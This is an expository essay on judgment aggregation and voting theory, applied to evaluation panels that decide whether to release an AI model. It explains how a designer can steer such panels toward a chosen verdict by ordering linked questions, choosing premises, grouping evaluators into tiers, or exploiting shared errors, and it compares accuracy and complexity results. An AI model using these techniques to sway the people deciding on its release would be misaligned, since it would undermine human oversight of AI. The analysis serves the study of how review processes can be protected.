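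Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, prove that a designer can reach exactly the results in what they call the Condorcet set by changing the order of questions in sequential majority voting. A consistent set of answers belongs to the Condorcet set if no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. For the release panel, it has three members: accept everything, accept only p, and accept only q. Rejecting both p and q is also consistent, but no order produces it, because it agrees with the majority only on r, while accepting only p agrees with the majority on both r and p.

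The designer can thus get either answer to any one of the three questions, but not every combination of answers. Nehring and colleagues call such a profile globally indeterminate. How easily such a profile arises depends on what the panel is deciding. When a panel ranks options, even a slight inconsistency can spread to every question, much as McKelvey's cycles spread across the whole space of policies, but when it selects a committee or allocates resources, the inconsistency can stay within a few questions.

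Nehring and colleagues defend majority rule against the charge that it becomes meaningless when majorities conflict. In their view, every member of the Condorcet set has some claim to represent the majority, and a believer in majority rule may have to treat several answers as acceptable. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the choice among those answers to whoever sets the order of the questions.

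### Quotas that make the order irrelevant

List also proves that no rule can solve the problem if it treats all evaluators alike, answers every question and applies the same test to every claim and its negation. Dietrich and List relax the last condition by letting quotas differ between claims. For example, a panel might accept "the scores are below the danger level" only if all its members do, but accept the negation if at least one member does.

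Their test for consistent quotas uses minimal inconsistent sets, which are sets of claims that contradict one another but become consistent if any one claim is removed. In the release example, {p, q, not r} is such a set. With n evaluators, the panel's answers are always consistent if and only if, for every minimal inconsistent set Z,

sum of the quotas for the claims in Z > n(|Z| − 1),

where |Z| is the number of claims in Z.

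A consistent evaluator must reject at least one claim in Z and so accepts at most |Z| − 1 of them. The n evaluators can then cast at most n(|Z| − 1) votes for these claims. If the quotas add up to more than that, the panel can never accept the whole set. If they don't, there is some profile in which every claim meets its quota, and the panel accepts an inconsistent set.

| Minimal inconsistent set | Sum must exceed | Simple majority | All three votes to accept p, q or r; one to reject |
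|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, not r | 6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |
| r, not p | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| r, not q | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Any claim and its negation | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

Simple majority falls one vote short of meeting the conditions. A rule that accepts each of p, q and r only if everyone agrees, and rejects it if even one person objects, meets them all. This rule also always produces an answer, and Dietrich and List prove that the order of the questions never matters under such quotas.

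No other quotas do this for the release panel. The panel can answer every question without contradiction only if the quotas for a claim and its negation add up to exactly four. Let a, b and c be the quotas for p, q and r. The middle two lines of the table then require c to be at least as large as both a and b, and the first line requires a + b to be at least c + 3. Since c is at least b, a must be at least three. Similarly, since c is at least a, b must be at least three, and therefore c must be too.

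The drawback is that each evaluator has a veto. In the release profile, evaluator 3 blocks p, evaluator 2 blocks q, and both block r. The panel therefore rejects all three claims in any order, which is the one consistent result that sequential majority voting could never produce. This result also contradicts a unanimous view, because every evaluator accepts at least one of p and q. The veto rule satisfies basic insensitivity but not focal insensitivity, which helps to explain why requiring both leaves only dictatorial rules on this agenda.

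Counting profiles gives some idea of how much the veto rule restricts release. Of the 64 possible profiles, a majority vote on r releases the model in 10, a majority vote on the reasons releases it in 16, and the veto rule releases it in one. The veto rule lets the panel avoid the six cases in which the two majority procedures disagree, but the panel also gives up nine releases on which they agree.

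A panel can use lower quotas if it is willing to leave some questions unanswered. Dietrich and List show that if every claim and its negation have the same quota, consistency requires more than n − n/z votes, where z is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. Here z is three, so a panel of nine needs seven votes. This quota prevents contradictory answers, but the order of the questions can still change what happens to the model. Suppose seven evaluators accept p, seven accept q and only five accept both. If the panel takes r last, it accepts p and q and must release the model. If it takes r first, neither r nor its negation gets seven votes, and the outcome may depend on the default.

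The required majority also grows with the number of reasons. If a release depends on nine separate claims, z is ten and the quota must exceed 90 percent. For some agendas, such as the one about weapons and action, no set of quotas guarantees complete and consistent answers. If the government replaces "if and only if" with "if", one solution exists, in which every member must agree that the weapons exist but a single member is enough to approve the action. Dietrich and List call this rule questionable.

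### When evaluators vote strategically

The designer's power over the agenda may depend on whether evaluators answer honestly even when they can see where their answers lead. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) show that evaluators' honesty depends on what they care about. Outcome-oriented evaluators care only whether the panel's verdict matches their own, while reason-oriented evaluators care only whether the panel's findings on the reasons match theirs.

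If everyone is outcome-oriented, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures become equivalent, so the designer gains nothing by switching between them. Under the premise-based procedure, an evaluator who opposes release can do no better than deny both p and q, whatever the others do, and one who favours release can do no better than accept both. Each evaluator therefore votes on the reasons according to the verdict they want. In the release example, p and q each fail by two to one and the panel withholds the model, just as it would if it voted directly on r.

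This is a stronger defence than the strategic voting that can protect a panel choosing among several plans, because the evaluators only need to know which verdict they want. When choosing among plans, they had to know one another's rankings and reason backwards from the final vote.

Strategic voting protects the verdict here, but it makes the recorded findings less accurate. The panel records that the testers failed to draw out the model's ability and that its scores are too high, although two of the three evaluators privately reject each finding. Anyone who relies on the findings, such as the team that decides what to test next, gets worse information than an honest vote would have given.

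If everyone is reason-oriented, honest voting is best under the premise-based procedure, and the designer keeps the power to get the model released. Specialists who care about their reputation for accurate findings may well behave this way. Dietrich and List point out that supporters of deliberative democracy, who tend to favour voting on the reasons, often assume that people have such motives. If people mainly want a particular outcome instead, the premise-based procedure gives them an incentive to lie.

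Evaluators can still gain by lying when the order is fixed in advance. Suppose List's ministers must vote on taxes first and defence last. The minister who wants more for health and defence, but cares most about defence, can vote against health. The health increase then fails, which leaves room in the budget for the defence increase to pass. Dietrich and List prove that, under mild conditions, a sequential quota rule is strategy-proof (no evaluator can gain by misreporting) if and only if it is path-independent. So if the designer can change a rule's result by changing the order, some evaluator can gain by lying in some profile.

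The veto rule avoids both problems on the release agenda, but a designer can remove this protection by adding one reasonable question, whether p and q really are necessary and sufficient for release. The 2005 paper by Dietrich and List shows that if the panel must also decide this question, every strategy-proof rule that always gives consistent, complete answers, and can accept or reject each claim, is a dictatorship.

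### Whether independence is worth its price

Independence is attractive mainly because, without it, a designer can reverse the panel's answer to one question by adding or removing other questions, and an evaluator can change that answer by lying about their judgement on another question. Every panel would want independence if its drawbacks were small.

However, independence prevents a group from reasoning from premises to conclusions. Dietrich (2006) objects that an independent rule must decide a conclusion r from the votes on r alone, even when the panel has just accepted the premises p and q. This is a serious defect for a body that has to give reasons, in addition to the vetoes and dictators.

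Independence also protects less than it seems to. Majority voting on each question satisfies it, yet the chair of the central bank still gets the forecast he wants. Stopping him requires independence across the whole scope, which only dictatorial or constant rules satisfy. Dietrich's later paper adds that independence depends on how the designer words the agenda. A rule can satisfy it for one agenda while the equivalent rule for an equivalent agenda violates it. As a general requirement, independence is therefore too restrictive for the protection it gives.

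The 2006 paper proposes a weaker version that applies only to a chosen set of premises, so it permits the premise-based procedure. That procedure always gives consistent answers if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is possible. If the premises also settle every question on the agenda and the number of evaluators is odd, the premise-based procedure is the only rule that treats the evaluators alike, decides every premise by the same method, never counts extra support for a premise against it, and always returns complete and consistent answers.

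But somebody still has to choose the premises, and Dietrich leaves open how. In the release example, this choice changes the decision. With p and q as premises, the panel releases the model. The designer could instead choose p and the claim that p and q are either both true or both false. These premises are also logically independent, and they settle the same questions. The panel accepts p by two to one and rejects the second premise by two to one, since only evaluator 1 gives p and q the same answer. It follows that q is false, so the panel withholds the model.

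A charter could rule out such an artificial premise by requiring every premise to match a question that evaluators actually investigate. That would help the release panel but not the central bank, because an economist might study growth, inflation and the link between them. Fixing the premises before anyone has judged the case is not enough either, because the designer of the release panel already knows which verdict a vote on the reasons can favour.

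## Grouping evaluators into panels and tiers

A designer who can't change the questions or their order may still be able to decide which evaluators vote together. In a nested review, evaluators vote in separate panels, and a higher panel or official combines the panels' verdicts. For example, three teams might each vote on whether to release a model, and the company releases it if at least two approve. When every tier uses majority rule, approval requires a majority of majorities, called a compound majority, which well under half of the evaluators can provide.

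### How small a winning group can be

Suppose nine evaluators sit in three panels of three. A model is released if two panels approve it, and each panel needs two votes to approve, so four of the nine evaluators can get it released. With 27 evaluators in three such groups of nine, release requires approval from two groups, so eight votes can be enough.

| Tiers | Evaluators | Smallest winning group | Share |
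|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20% |

When panels of three decide by majority at each of n tiers, the smallest share of evaluators who can determine the outcome is (2/3)ⁿ. For panels of k members, where k is odd, it is ((k + 1)/(2k))ⁿ. As the total number of evaluators grows, this share falls more slowly with larger panels, but it still falls.

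*Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) proves that, for a given number of evaluators in two tiers, a minority can win with the fewest votes when the number of panels equals the number of members in each panel. If 81 evaluators vote as one group, approval takes 41 votes. It can take as few as 28 with three panels of 27 or 27 panels of three, and as few as 25 with nine panels of nine.

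### Choosing who sits together

With nine evaluators in three panels of three, the designer can get either verdict whenever four or five of them approve.

| Approvals | Approvals in each panel | Panels that approve | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | release |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | withhold |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 2 | release |
| 5 | 3, 1, 1 | 1 | withhold |

With four approvals, the designer can get the model released by placing two of the approving evaluators in each of two panels. With five, the designer can still block release by placing three in one panel, where two would have been enough, and the other two in separate panels, where each is outvoted. No arrangement releases the model with three or fewer approvals or withholds it with six or more.

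Assigning seats at random would rarely help the minority. There are 126 ways to place four approvals in nine seats. In 27 of them, two panels get two approvals each (three choices of the panel that gets none, and three ways of seating each pair). The model is therefore released in 21 percent of random draws, whereas a designer who knows the votes can arrange the seats to guarantee its release. The gap widens with more tiers. Eight approvals among 27 evaluators win in about one random draw in a thousand, but a designer can still guarantee the win.

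Panels of unequal size give the designer much more power. If two evaluators approve the model and each sits alone on a panel, while the other seven form the third panel, the model passes by two panels to one even if all seven oppose it. The same arrangement lets two opponents defeat seven supporters. Unless panels must be equal in size, the designer can therefore get either verdict whenever two to seven of the nine evaluators approve. A one-person panel may also not raise suspicion, since a company may have only one expert on a subject.

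In elections this practice is called gerrymandering, after Elbridge Gerry, the Massachusetts governor who created a salamander-shaped district in 1812. Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, note that the United States has not permitted districts of unequal population since a 1964 court case, while French law still lets district populations differ by about 20 percent.

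### Counting by evaluator or by test

The designer can group the evaluators' answers as well as the evaluators themselves. Suppose five evaluators each run the same three tests, and everyone agrees that a model should pass overall if it passes most of the tests.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Evaluator 2 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
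| Evaluator 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Evaluator 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Evaluator 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Majority | fail | fail | fail | pass |

If the company counts the evaluators' verdicts, the model passes by three to two. If it first combines the evaluators' results on each test, the model fails all three tests, each by three to two. Only six of the 15 results are passes, the smallest number that can win when five panels have three votes each.

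This is Ostrogorski's paradox. In the usual example, each voter chooses the party they agree with on most issues, and the winning party holds the minority position on every issue. In *Compound Majority Paradoxes*, Nurmi (1999) places such cases under the agenda of voting because they depend on how issues are presented to the voters.

### Rules that regrouping can't affect

Bervoets and Merlin ask which rules return the same verdict however the designer groups the evaluators. They let panels differ in size, and assume that a unanimous panel reports its members' shared view and that the higher panel sees the verdicts but not the votes behind them. For yes-or-no questions, only constant rules and unanimity rules meet this requirement. A constant rule always returns the same verdict, and a unanimity rule returns one particular verdict only if every evaluator agrees on it.

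Suppose there are three panels and two of the nine evaluators approve. If those two form a panel of their own, the panels report one yes and two noes. If each is the only member of a separate panel, the panels report two yeses and one no. Regrouping must not change the result, so the higher panel has to return the same verdict in both cases. Three panels can only disagree in these two ways, so it must return that verdict whenever they disagree.

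If that verdict is to withhold, an opponent who is alone on a panel can block the release. Moving that opponent into a larger panel mustn't change the result, so the larger panel must also withhold, however many of its members approve. Unless the rule withholds every model, it therefore gives each evaluator a veto. (If the verdict in a disagreement is to release, each evaluator can force a release instead.) The veto rule that made the order of linked questions irrelevant also makes the grouping irrelevant, with the same drawback.

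With more than two options, every rule that passes is either constant or lets each voter alone overturn some otherwise unanimous vote. Bervoets and Merlin also tried a weaker assumption, under which only a one-person panel has to report its member's view. For yes-or-no questions, this added only one new family of rules, which depend on whether the number of votes for an option is odd or even. They could not extend the proof to equal panels of three or more, though they expect the same result.

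Giving larger panels more weight doesn't solve the problem. *Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers, 2008) finds that if direct and indirect votes must agree, rules that treat voters alike and respect unanimity let each voter veto certain options. *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers, 2009) shows that such rules must either ignore the proportions of votes for each option or give a different result for every set of proportions. A yes-or-no verdict can't do the second because it can't distinguish 60 percent support from 70 percent.

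A panel can make that distinction, however, by reporting its vote count. If the higher panel adds up the counts from all the panels, the grouping no longer matters, because the procedure has become a single vote. This remedy is harder to apply when evaluators rank options. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) shows that no procedure can then be immune to regrouping while also respecting unanimous preferences, treating voters alike and treating options alike, even if there are infinitely many options.

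### Ties that keep the status quo

Panels with an even number of members need a rule for ties, and the usual default is to leave things as they are. *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations* (Galam, 2005) models what happens when this default applies at every tier. Each member of an organisation supports either the ruling party or its challenger. Randomly formed panels elect representatives, who form new panels that elect representatives of their own, and so on up to a president.

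If a share p of the members supports the challenger, a panel of three elects a challenger with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is less than p whenever p is below one half, so a minority's share shrinks at every tier. In a panel of four, a tie goes to the ruling party, so a challenger needs at least three votes and wins with probability p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p).

| Tier | Panels of three, 45% support | Panels of four, 45% support | Panels of four, 70% support |
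|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| 1 | 43% | 24% | 65% |
| 2 | 39% | 5% | 57% |
| 3 | 34% | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 26% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 17% | 0% | 3% |
| 6 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In panels of four, the challenger's support stays the same from tier to tier only if p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) = p. Apart from 0 and 1, the solution is p = (1 + √13)/6, or about 77 percent. With enough tiers, a challenger with less support than this almost always loses, so the ruling party needs only about 23 percent to stay in power. In panels of six, ties are less common, and the challenger's threshold falls to 65 percent. *Dictatorship from majority rule voting* (2000), an earlier study of the same process, found that abstention makes the thresholds even more unequal.

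Few reviews have six tiers, which would take 4,096 evaluators in panels of four, but three tiers are enough to turn 70 percent support into a 42 percent chance of winning. Even with two tiers, a designer who chooses the panels can distort the result more than random assignment would. Suppose 16 evaluators sit in four panels of four, 12 of them approve releasing a model, and any tie withholds it. If the designer puts two opponents in each of two panels, those panels tie and the higher panel then ties too, so the model is withheld. Random assignment would produce this result 12 percent of the time. If ties released the model instead, four well-placed supporters could get it released despite 12 opponents.

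Tiers can also hide disagreement from the people at the top. In one of Galam's simulations, nearly 69 percent of the members oppose the president, yet the two levels just below the president unanimously support the ruling party. The model leaves out strategy and persuasion among members, so it is weak evidence about real organisations. But tiers can hide disagreement even without the model's assumptions, because a higher panel that receives only verdicts can't tell a unanimous panel from a divided one.

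### Whether tiers make a verdict more accurate

Organisations usually justify layers of review by saying that more checks catch more mistakes. The classic argument for consulting many people is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that all evaluators have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one evaluator's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) explains that the voting procedure can be almost perfectly competent even when each voter is only slightly competent.

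If each evaluator is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of nine 73 percent and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each evaluator is right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right.

Dividing the nine evaluators into three panels of three loses some of this gain. Each panel is right with probability 0.648, and a majority of the three panels is right with probability 0.716, compared with 0.733 for a single majority vote among all nine.

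The seating count above explains the difference in accuracy. The two procedures can disagree only when four or five evaluators are right, and then in only 27 of the 126 ways of seating them. In those seatings, the single vote follows the majority, while the tiers give the wrong answer when five evaluators are right and the correct answer when four are. Five are right in 25.1 percent of cases and four in 16.7 percent, so the tiers lose more often than they gain. Multiplying the 8.4-point gap by 27/126 gives the 1.8 points that separate the two procedures.

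Böttcher and Kernell prove that under Condorcet's assumptions, a single vote is always more accurate than splitting evaluators into equal panels arranged in tiers. When evaluators are equally competent and independent, the number of approvals contains all the information in their votes about the model. Tiers make the verdict also depend on how the evaluators were grouped, which adds only noise.

Böttcher and Kernell show that large groups using nested reviews are least accurate when the number of panels equals the number of members per panel, which is also the arrangement that lets the smallest minority win. In small groups, how the evaluators are divided into panels hardly matters. With 15 evaluators of competence 0.6, five panels of three and three panels of five are both right 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for a single vote of all 15.

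These losses are modest if evaluators are assigned to panels at random, but far larger if a designer knows the votes and wants a particular verdict. Four or five of the nine evaluators are right in 42 percent of cases, and in all of those cases the designer can get either verdict by choosing who sits on each panel.

Tiers can improve accuracy when turnout and competence are correlated across groups. Böttcher and Kernell give an example with three groups of five. In two groups, members are right with probability ε, but only three of the five vote. In the third, all five vote, and members are right with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.9, close to where the gap is widest, a nested vote is right about 95 percent of the time, and a single vote of everyone who turns out is right only about 68 percent of the time. The tiers help because each group gets one vote however few of its members turn up, so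 the two competent groups can outvote the third.

This example depends on which group is competent. If it were the third group, the tiers would be right about 5 percent of the time and the single vote about 32 percent. When turnout varies but competence doesn't, a single vote is still better. A designer who defends tiers on these grounds has to know which groups are reliable, and the review was often supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

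### Requiring every approval or only one

Evaluators may be better at recognising good models than bad ones, and a wrong release may do far more harm than a wrong refusal. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two structures that handle these errors differently. In a hierarchy, every tier must approve a project. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a project that one evaluator rejects can still be approved by the next.

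Suppose each evaluator approves a good model with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

| Structure | Good models released | Bad models released |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 90% | 30% |
| Two evaluators, both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Two evaluators, either may approve | 99% | 51% |
| Three evaluators, all must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Three evaluators, majority | 97.2% | 21.6% |
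| Three evaluators, any may approve | 99.9% | 65.7% |

The majority of three does better than a single evaluator in both columns. Each of the other structures does better in one column and worse in the other. A designer who just wants the model released doesn't need to know whether it is good, because requiring only one approval makes release more likely either way.

With two evaluators, the structures give different results only when the evaluators disagree. They disagree about 18 percent of good models and 42 percent of bad ones, so disagreement is evidence that a model is bad. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that one approval should be enough if the disputed models are worth releasing on average, and that both approvals should be required otherwise.

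Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the comparison to committees of any size and quota. Let β be the harm from releasing every bad model divided by the benefit from releasing every good one. With three evaluators, the best structure is the one with the highest value of

share of good models released − β × share of bad models released.

With the figures above, requiring a single approval is best if β is below about 0.06, a majority if β is between 0.06 and 1.29, and unanimity if β is higher. If half of all models are good, and a bad release does ten times as much harm as a good release does good, β is 10 and all three evaluators should have to approve. If 95 percent of models are good, β falls to about 0.53 and a majority is better. A designer who wants an easier path to release can therefore argue for it by claiming that bad models are rare, and the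 evaluators' votes on a single model aren't enough to test that claim.

Requiring unanimity can also change how evaluators vote. Böttcher and Kernell cite a finding by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that a unanimity rule makes juries more likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty. A strategic juror knows that their vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict, and may take this as evidence of guilt that outweighs their own doubts.

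The same reasoning applies to three evaluators who must all approve. Two honest approvals are nine times as likely for a good model as for a bad one, while one honest rejection is seven times as likely for a bad model. An evaluator with a negative finding should therefore approve anyway if β is below 9/7, or about 1.29. Unanimity is too strict in exactly this range, and a majority rule would do better. Sah and Stiglitz find that evaluators like these have no incentive to misreport, but in their model an evaluator can only follow their evidence or vote against it, not approve regardless of what they find.

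A stronger argument for tiers is that they save work. A committee of three always needs three evaluations. A three-tier hierarchy stops at the first rejection, so it needs on average 2.71 evaluations for a good model and 1.39 for a bad one. A polyarchy stops at the first approval, so it needs on average 1.11 for a good model and 2.19 for a bad one. When evaluations are expensive, the saving can justify a less accurate structure, although Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential reviews may take longer than a committee that does all its evaluations at once.

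Combining the two structures can reduce both kinds of error. If two pairs of evaluators review each model, and approval by both members of either pair is enough to release it, 96 percent of good models and 17 percent of bad ones are released. Replacing each evaluator with such a group of four, for 16 people in total, changes these figures to 99.5 percent and 6 percent. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough repetitions lead to perfect decisions, and that only the cost prevents this. But a simple committee can do the same. If the 16 people vote once and ten approvals are required, they release 99.95 percent of good models and 0.7 percent of bad ones.

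### Accuracy of a vote on the reasons

The choice between voting on the reasons and voting on the verdict also affects accuracy. In the release example, the model may be released only if p and q are both true. *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* (Miyashita, 2021) proves that, under Condorcet's assumptions, voting on the reasons becomes certain to give the right answer as the group grows, while voting on the verdict does so only if a further condition holds.

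A large group can go wrong when it votes on the verdict. Suppose each evaluator is right about each claim with probability 0.6, and both claims are true. An evaluator accepts both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so most evaluators will usually oppose a release they should support, and a larger group is even more likely to reject it. To avoid this, each evaluator would have to be right about each claim more than about 71 percent of the time, since 0.71² is just over one half.

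A panel of nine gives a less one-sided picture.

| Which claims are true | Released by a vote on the reasons | Released by a vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both (release is right) | 54% | 19% |
| Only one (release is wrong) | 20% | 4% |
| Neither (release is wrong) | 7% | 1% |

If the four combinations of true and false are equally likely, the vote on the verdict is right 77.5 percent of the time and the vote on the reasons 76.9 percent. The vote on the verdict does slightly better because it refuses nearly everything, and three-quarters of cases deserve refusal. As the group grows, the accuracy of the vote on the verdict settles at 75 percent, while that of the vote on the reasons approaches 100 percent. So Miyashita's theorem is a good argument for voting on the reasons in a large group, but a panel of nine still has to weigh the two kinds of error.

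A panel that votes on the reasons may also reach the right verdict through wrong findings. If only p is true and the panel accepts only q, it is right to withhold the model, but for the wrong reason. The verdict's accuracy therefore overstates that of the findings.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

All these gains depend on evaluators making different mistakes. Suppose three evaluators are each right two-thirds of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right 74 percent of the time. But suppose half the cases are easy and all three get them right, while the other half are misleading and only one evaluator gets each of them right. Each evaluator is still right two-thirds of the time, but the majority is right only half the time, so any one of them would do better alone. If instead exactly two evaluators were right in every case, the majority would always be right.

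*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) describes how positive correlation between votes, which arises when voters share sources of information or follow the same opinion leaders, can weaken or reverse the benefit of adding voters. Some kinds of negative correlation can increase that benefit. Positive correlation is a particular concern for panels of AI models, which often make the same mistakes.

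Shared errors are the strongest objection to the claim that several layers make a review safe. If one evaluator would release 30 percent of bad models, three independent evaluators who must all agree to a release would let through 2.7 percent. If all three have the same blind spot, they release 30 percent, the same as one evaluator. If they make the same judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, they release about 16 percent, six times as many as fully independent evaluators would.

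The designer can make these shared errors more or less harmful by choosing which evaluators sit on which panel. Suppose four of nine evaluators rely on the same source and always vote alike, the other five judge independently, and each evaluator is right 60 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Probability of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| One vote of all nine | 62.5% |
| Three of the four in one panel, the fourth in another | 66.0% |
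| Two of the four in each of two panels | 60.0% |

Here tiers can beat a single vote, because seating three of the four together limits most of their influence to one panel. Splitting them into two pairs gives them a majority in two panels, so they decide every verdict however the other five vote. Böttcher and Kernell leave correlated information to future research, so their proof that a single vote is best doesn't cover this case. A designer could defend either arrangement, the first because it keeps people with a common source together and the second because it spreads them out.

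## What a designer must know and compute

A designer who wants a reachable verdict must still find a procedure that produces it. There may be too many procedures to search, and the designer may not know how the evaluators will judge. Computer scientists, who call the designer's task "control", have mostly studied the first obstacle. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) argued that computational difficulty protects some voting rules that a designer could in principle control, but not others.

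### Easy and hard searches

Suppose nine evaluators rank 20 options and the designer chooses the order of voting. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, and a computer trying a million per second would need about 77,000 years to try them all. But a method that takes about n·m² steps for n evaluators and m options would finish in a few thousand steps. Such a method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

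Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Suppose someone wants to divide voting blocs of different sizes into two sides with equal numbers of votes. Anyone can check a proposed split by adding up each side, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds an equal split when one exists. Problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time form the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem.

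For problems in coNP, a "no" answer is easy to confirm because one counterexample is enough. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems appear to be harder still. De Haan (2016) explains in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* that even checking a proposed solution to one of these means solving an NP-complete problem.

The results below assume that the designer knows every evaluator's judgements and that evaluators are sincere.

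| Lever | What the designer must find out | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options, successive procedure | Does some order make my option win? | Polynomial, about n·m² steps |
| Order of options, amendment procedure | Does some order make my option win? | Polynomial, about n·m² + m³ steps |
| Groups of voters, Condorcet voting | Does some split into two first-round groups make my option win? | NP-complete |
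| Choice of questions, Kemeny rule | Does some agenda make the panel accept my claims? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Order of linked questions | Does some order make the panel accept my claim? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Order of linked questions | Does some order produce my complete set of answers? | coNP-complete |

### Finding an order for the options

Bredereck and colleagues build an order for the successive procedure from back to front. The designer puts the favoured option last, then repeatedly adds to the front any option that no majority prefers to everything behind it.

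In the earlier example, the three evaluators rank the four test plans b, c, d, a; a, b, c, d; and c, d, a, b. A designer who wants d puts it last. Plan a can go just before d, because a majority prefers d to a. Plan b can go before those two, because only evaluator 1 prefers it to both a and d. Plan c couldn't go there, because evaluators 1 and 3 prefer it to both a and d, but it can go before all three other plans, because only evaluator 3 ranks it first. The final order is c, b, a, d.

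The designer never has to undo a step, because an option that cannot win against the options behind it still cannot win when others join them. If no remaining option can go in front, no order works. Under the amendment procedure, the designer needs the extra m³ steps to find the chain of victories that gives the order.

Computational difficulty therefore protects neither procedure, but in the 135 sets of real rankings that Bredereck and colleagues tested, a designer could have made few losing options win by changing the order. With three or four options, an average of 15.7 percent of the losing options could have won under some order in the successive procedure, and none could have won in the amendment procedure. With five or more options, the figures were 8.1 and 3.5 percent.

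### Changing the voters or the list of options

Bartholdi and colleagues compared plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, with Condorcet voting, in which an option wins only if it beats every other option one-on-one. The two rules have opposite weaknesses. Under plurality voting, a designer who can add voters from a limited pool only has to pick those who rank the favoured option first. Under Condorcet voting, choosing which voters to add is NP-complete, because a new voter may help the option against one rival and hurt it against another.

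Condorcet voting is easy to control by changing the list of options. Adding rivals can never turn a losing option into a Condorcet winner, but removing exactly the rivals that beat it will. Under plurality voting, by contrast, removing a rival redistributes its first-place votes among the remaining options, and choosing which rivals to add or remove is NP-complete.

In the partition problem, the designer splits the voters into two groups, each group selects a winner, and everyone then votes on the winners. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (2012) gives two versions, which differ in whether tied winners in a group all advance or all drop out.

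A panel that only decides whether to release a model is much easier to divide. The designer only has to seat the approving evaluators in bare majorities, even though there are about three quadrillion ways to divide 27 evaluators into nine panels of three.

### Choosing and ordering linked questions

De Haan studies a designer who adds or drops questions under the Kemeny rule, which selects the consistent set of answers that contradicts the fewest individual answers. In the release example, this rule gives a three-way tie. If the designer drops p, the panel accepts q, rejects r and withholds the model. The designer can instead get a release by keeping all three questions and adding two claims, "p is false or q is true" and "q is false or p is true". The evaluators accept each by two to one. Accepting all five claims now contradicts six individual answers, and every other consistent set contradicts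 at least seven.

A designer can find such tricks by hand when there are three questions. With many complicated questions, finding them is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if the designer can drop any question except those about the desired claims. A designer can also merge several questions into one, as when the release panel votes on r alone. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls this a bundling attack.

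A designer who cannot remove any questions can still choose their order. Baumeister, Boes and Weishaupt (2021) call this manipulative design in *Complexity of Sequential Rules in Judgment Aggregation*. They consider panels that decide each question by a quota unless earlier answers settle it. They find, surprisingly, that it is easier to determine whether some order produces a given set of answers to all the questions than a given answer to one question.

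This is because a designer who wants a complete set of answers knows which questions to put first, namely those on which the majority already agrees with the designer. Suppose the designer wants the release panel to accept p and reject q and r, and the majority agrees only about p and r. The designer puts p and r first and checks whether the answers imply that q is false. They do, so the order works. If they didn't, no other order would work either. A designer who wants only a single answer also has to work out which majority answers to put first, and there may be a huge number of combinations.

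Complexity can also hinder honest people. Baumeister and colleagues show that checking whether a claim passes in every order is as hard as finding an order in which it fails. Even computing the verdict for a given order is NP-hard, because the panel must repeatedly check what its earlier answers imply. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) finds that verdicts are easy to compute under quota rules and the premise-based procedure, but hard under a rule like Kemeny's. A panel that chose such a rule to obstruct designers might be unable to compute its own verdict.

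### Why hardness protects small panels so little

NP-hardness describes the worst case. It means that no method is likely to solve every instance quickly, but a particular panel may still be easy to control. De Haan gives this warning about his own results, and Endriss and colleagues caution against treating hardness as practical protection. With a panel of nine, there are often so few possibilities that a computer can try them all.

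| Choice | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| Orders of four options or questions | 24 |
| Orders of eight options or questions | 40,320 |
| Nine evaluators in three panels of three | 280 |
| Nine evaluators in any number of panels of any size | 21,147 |
| Which of the nine evaluators sit | 511 |
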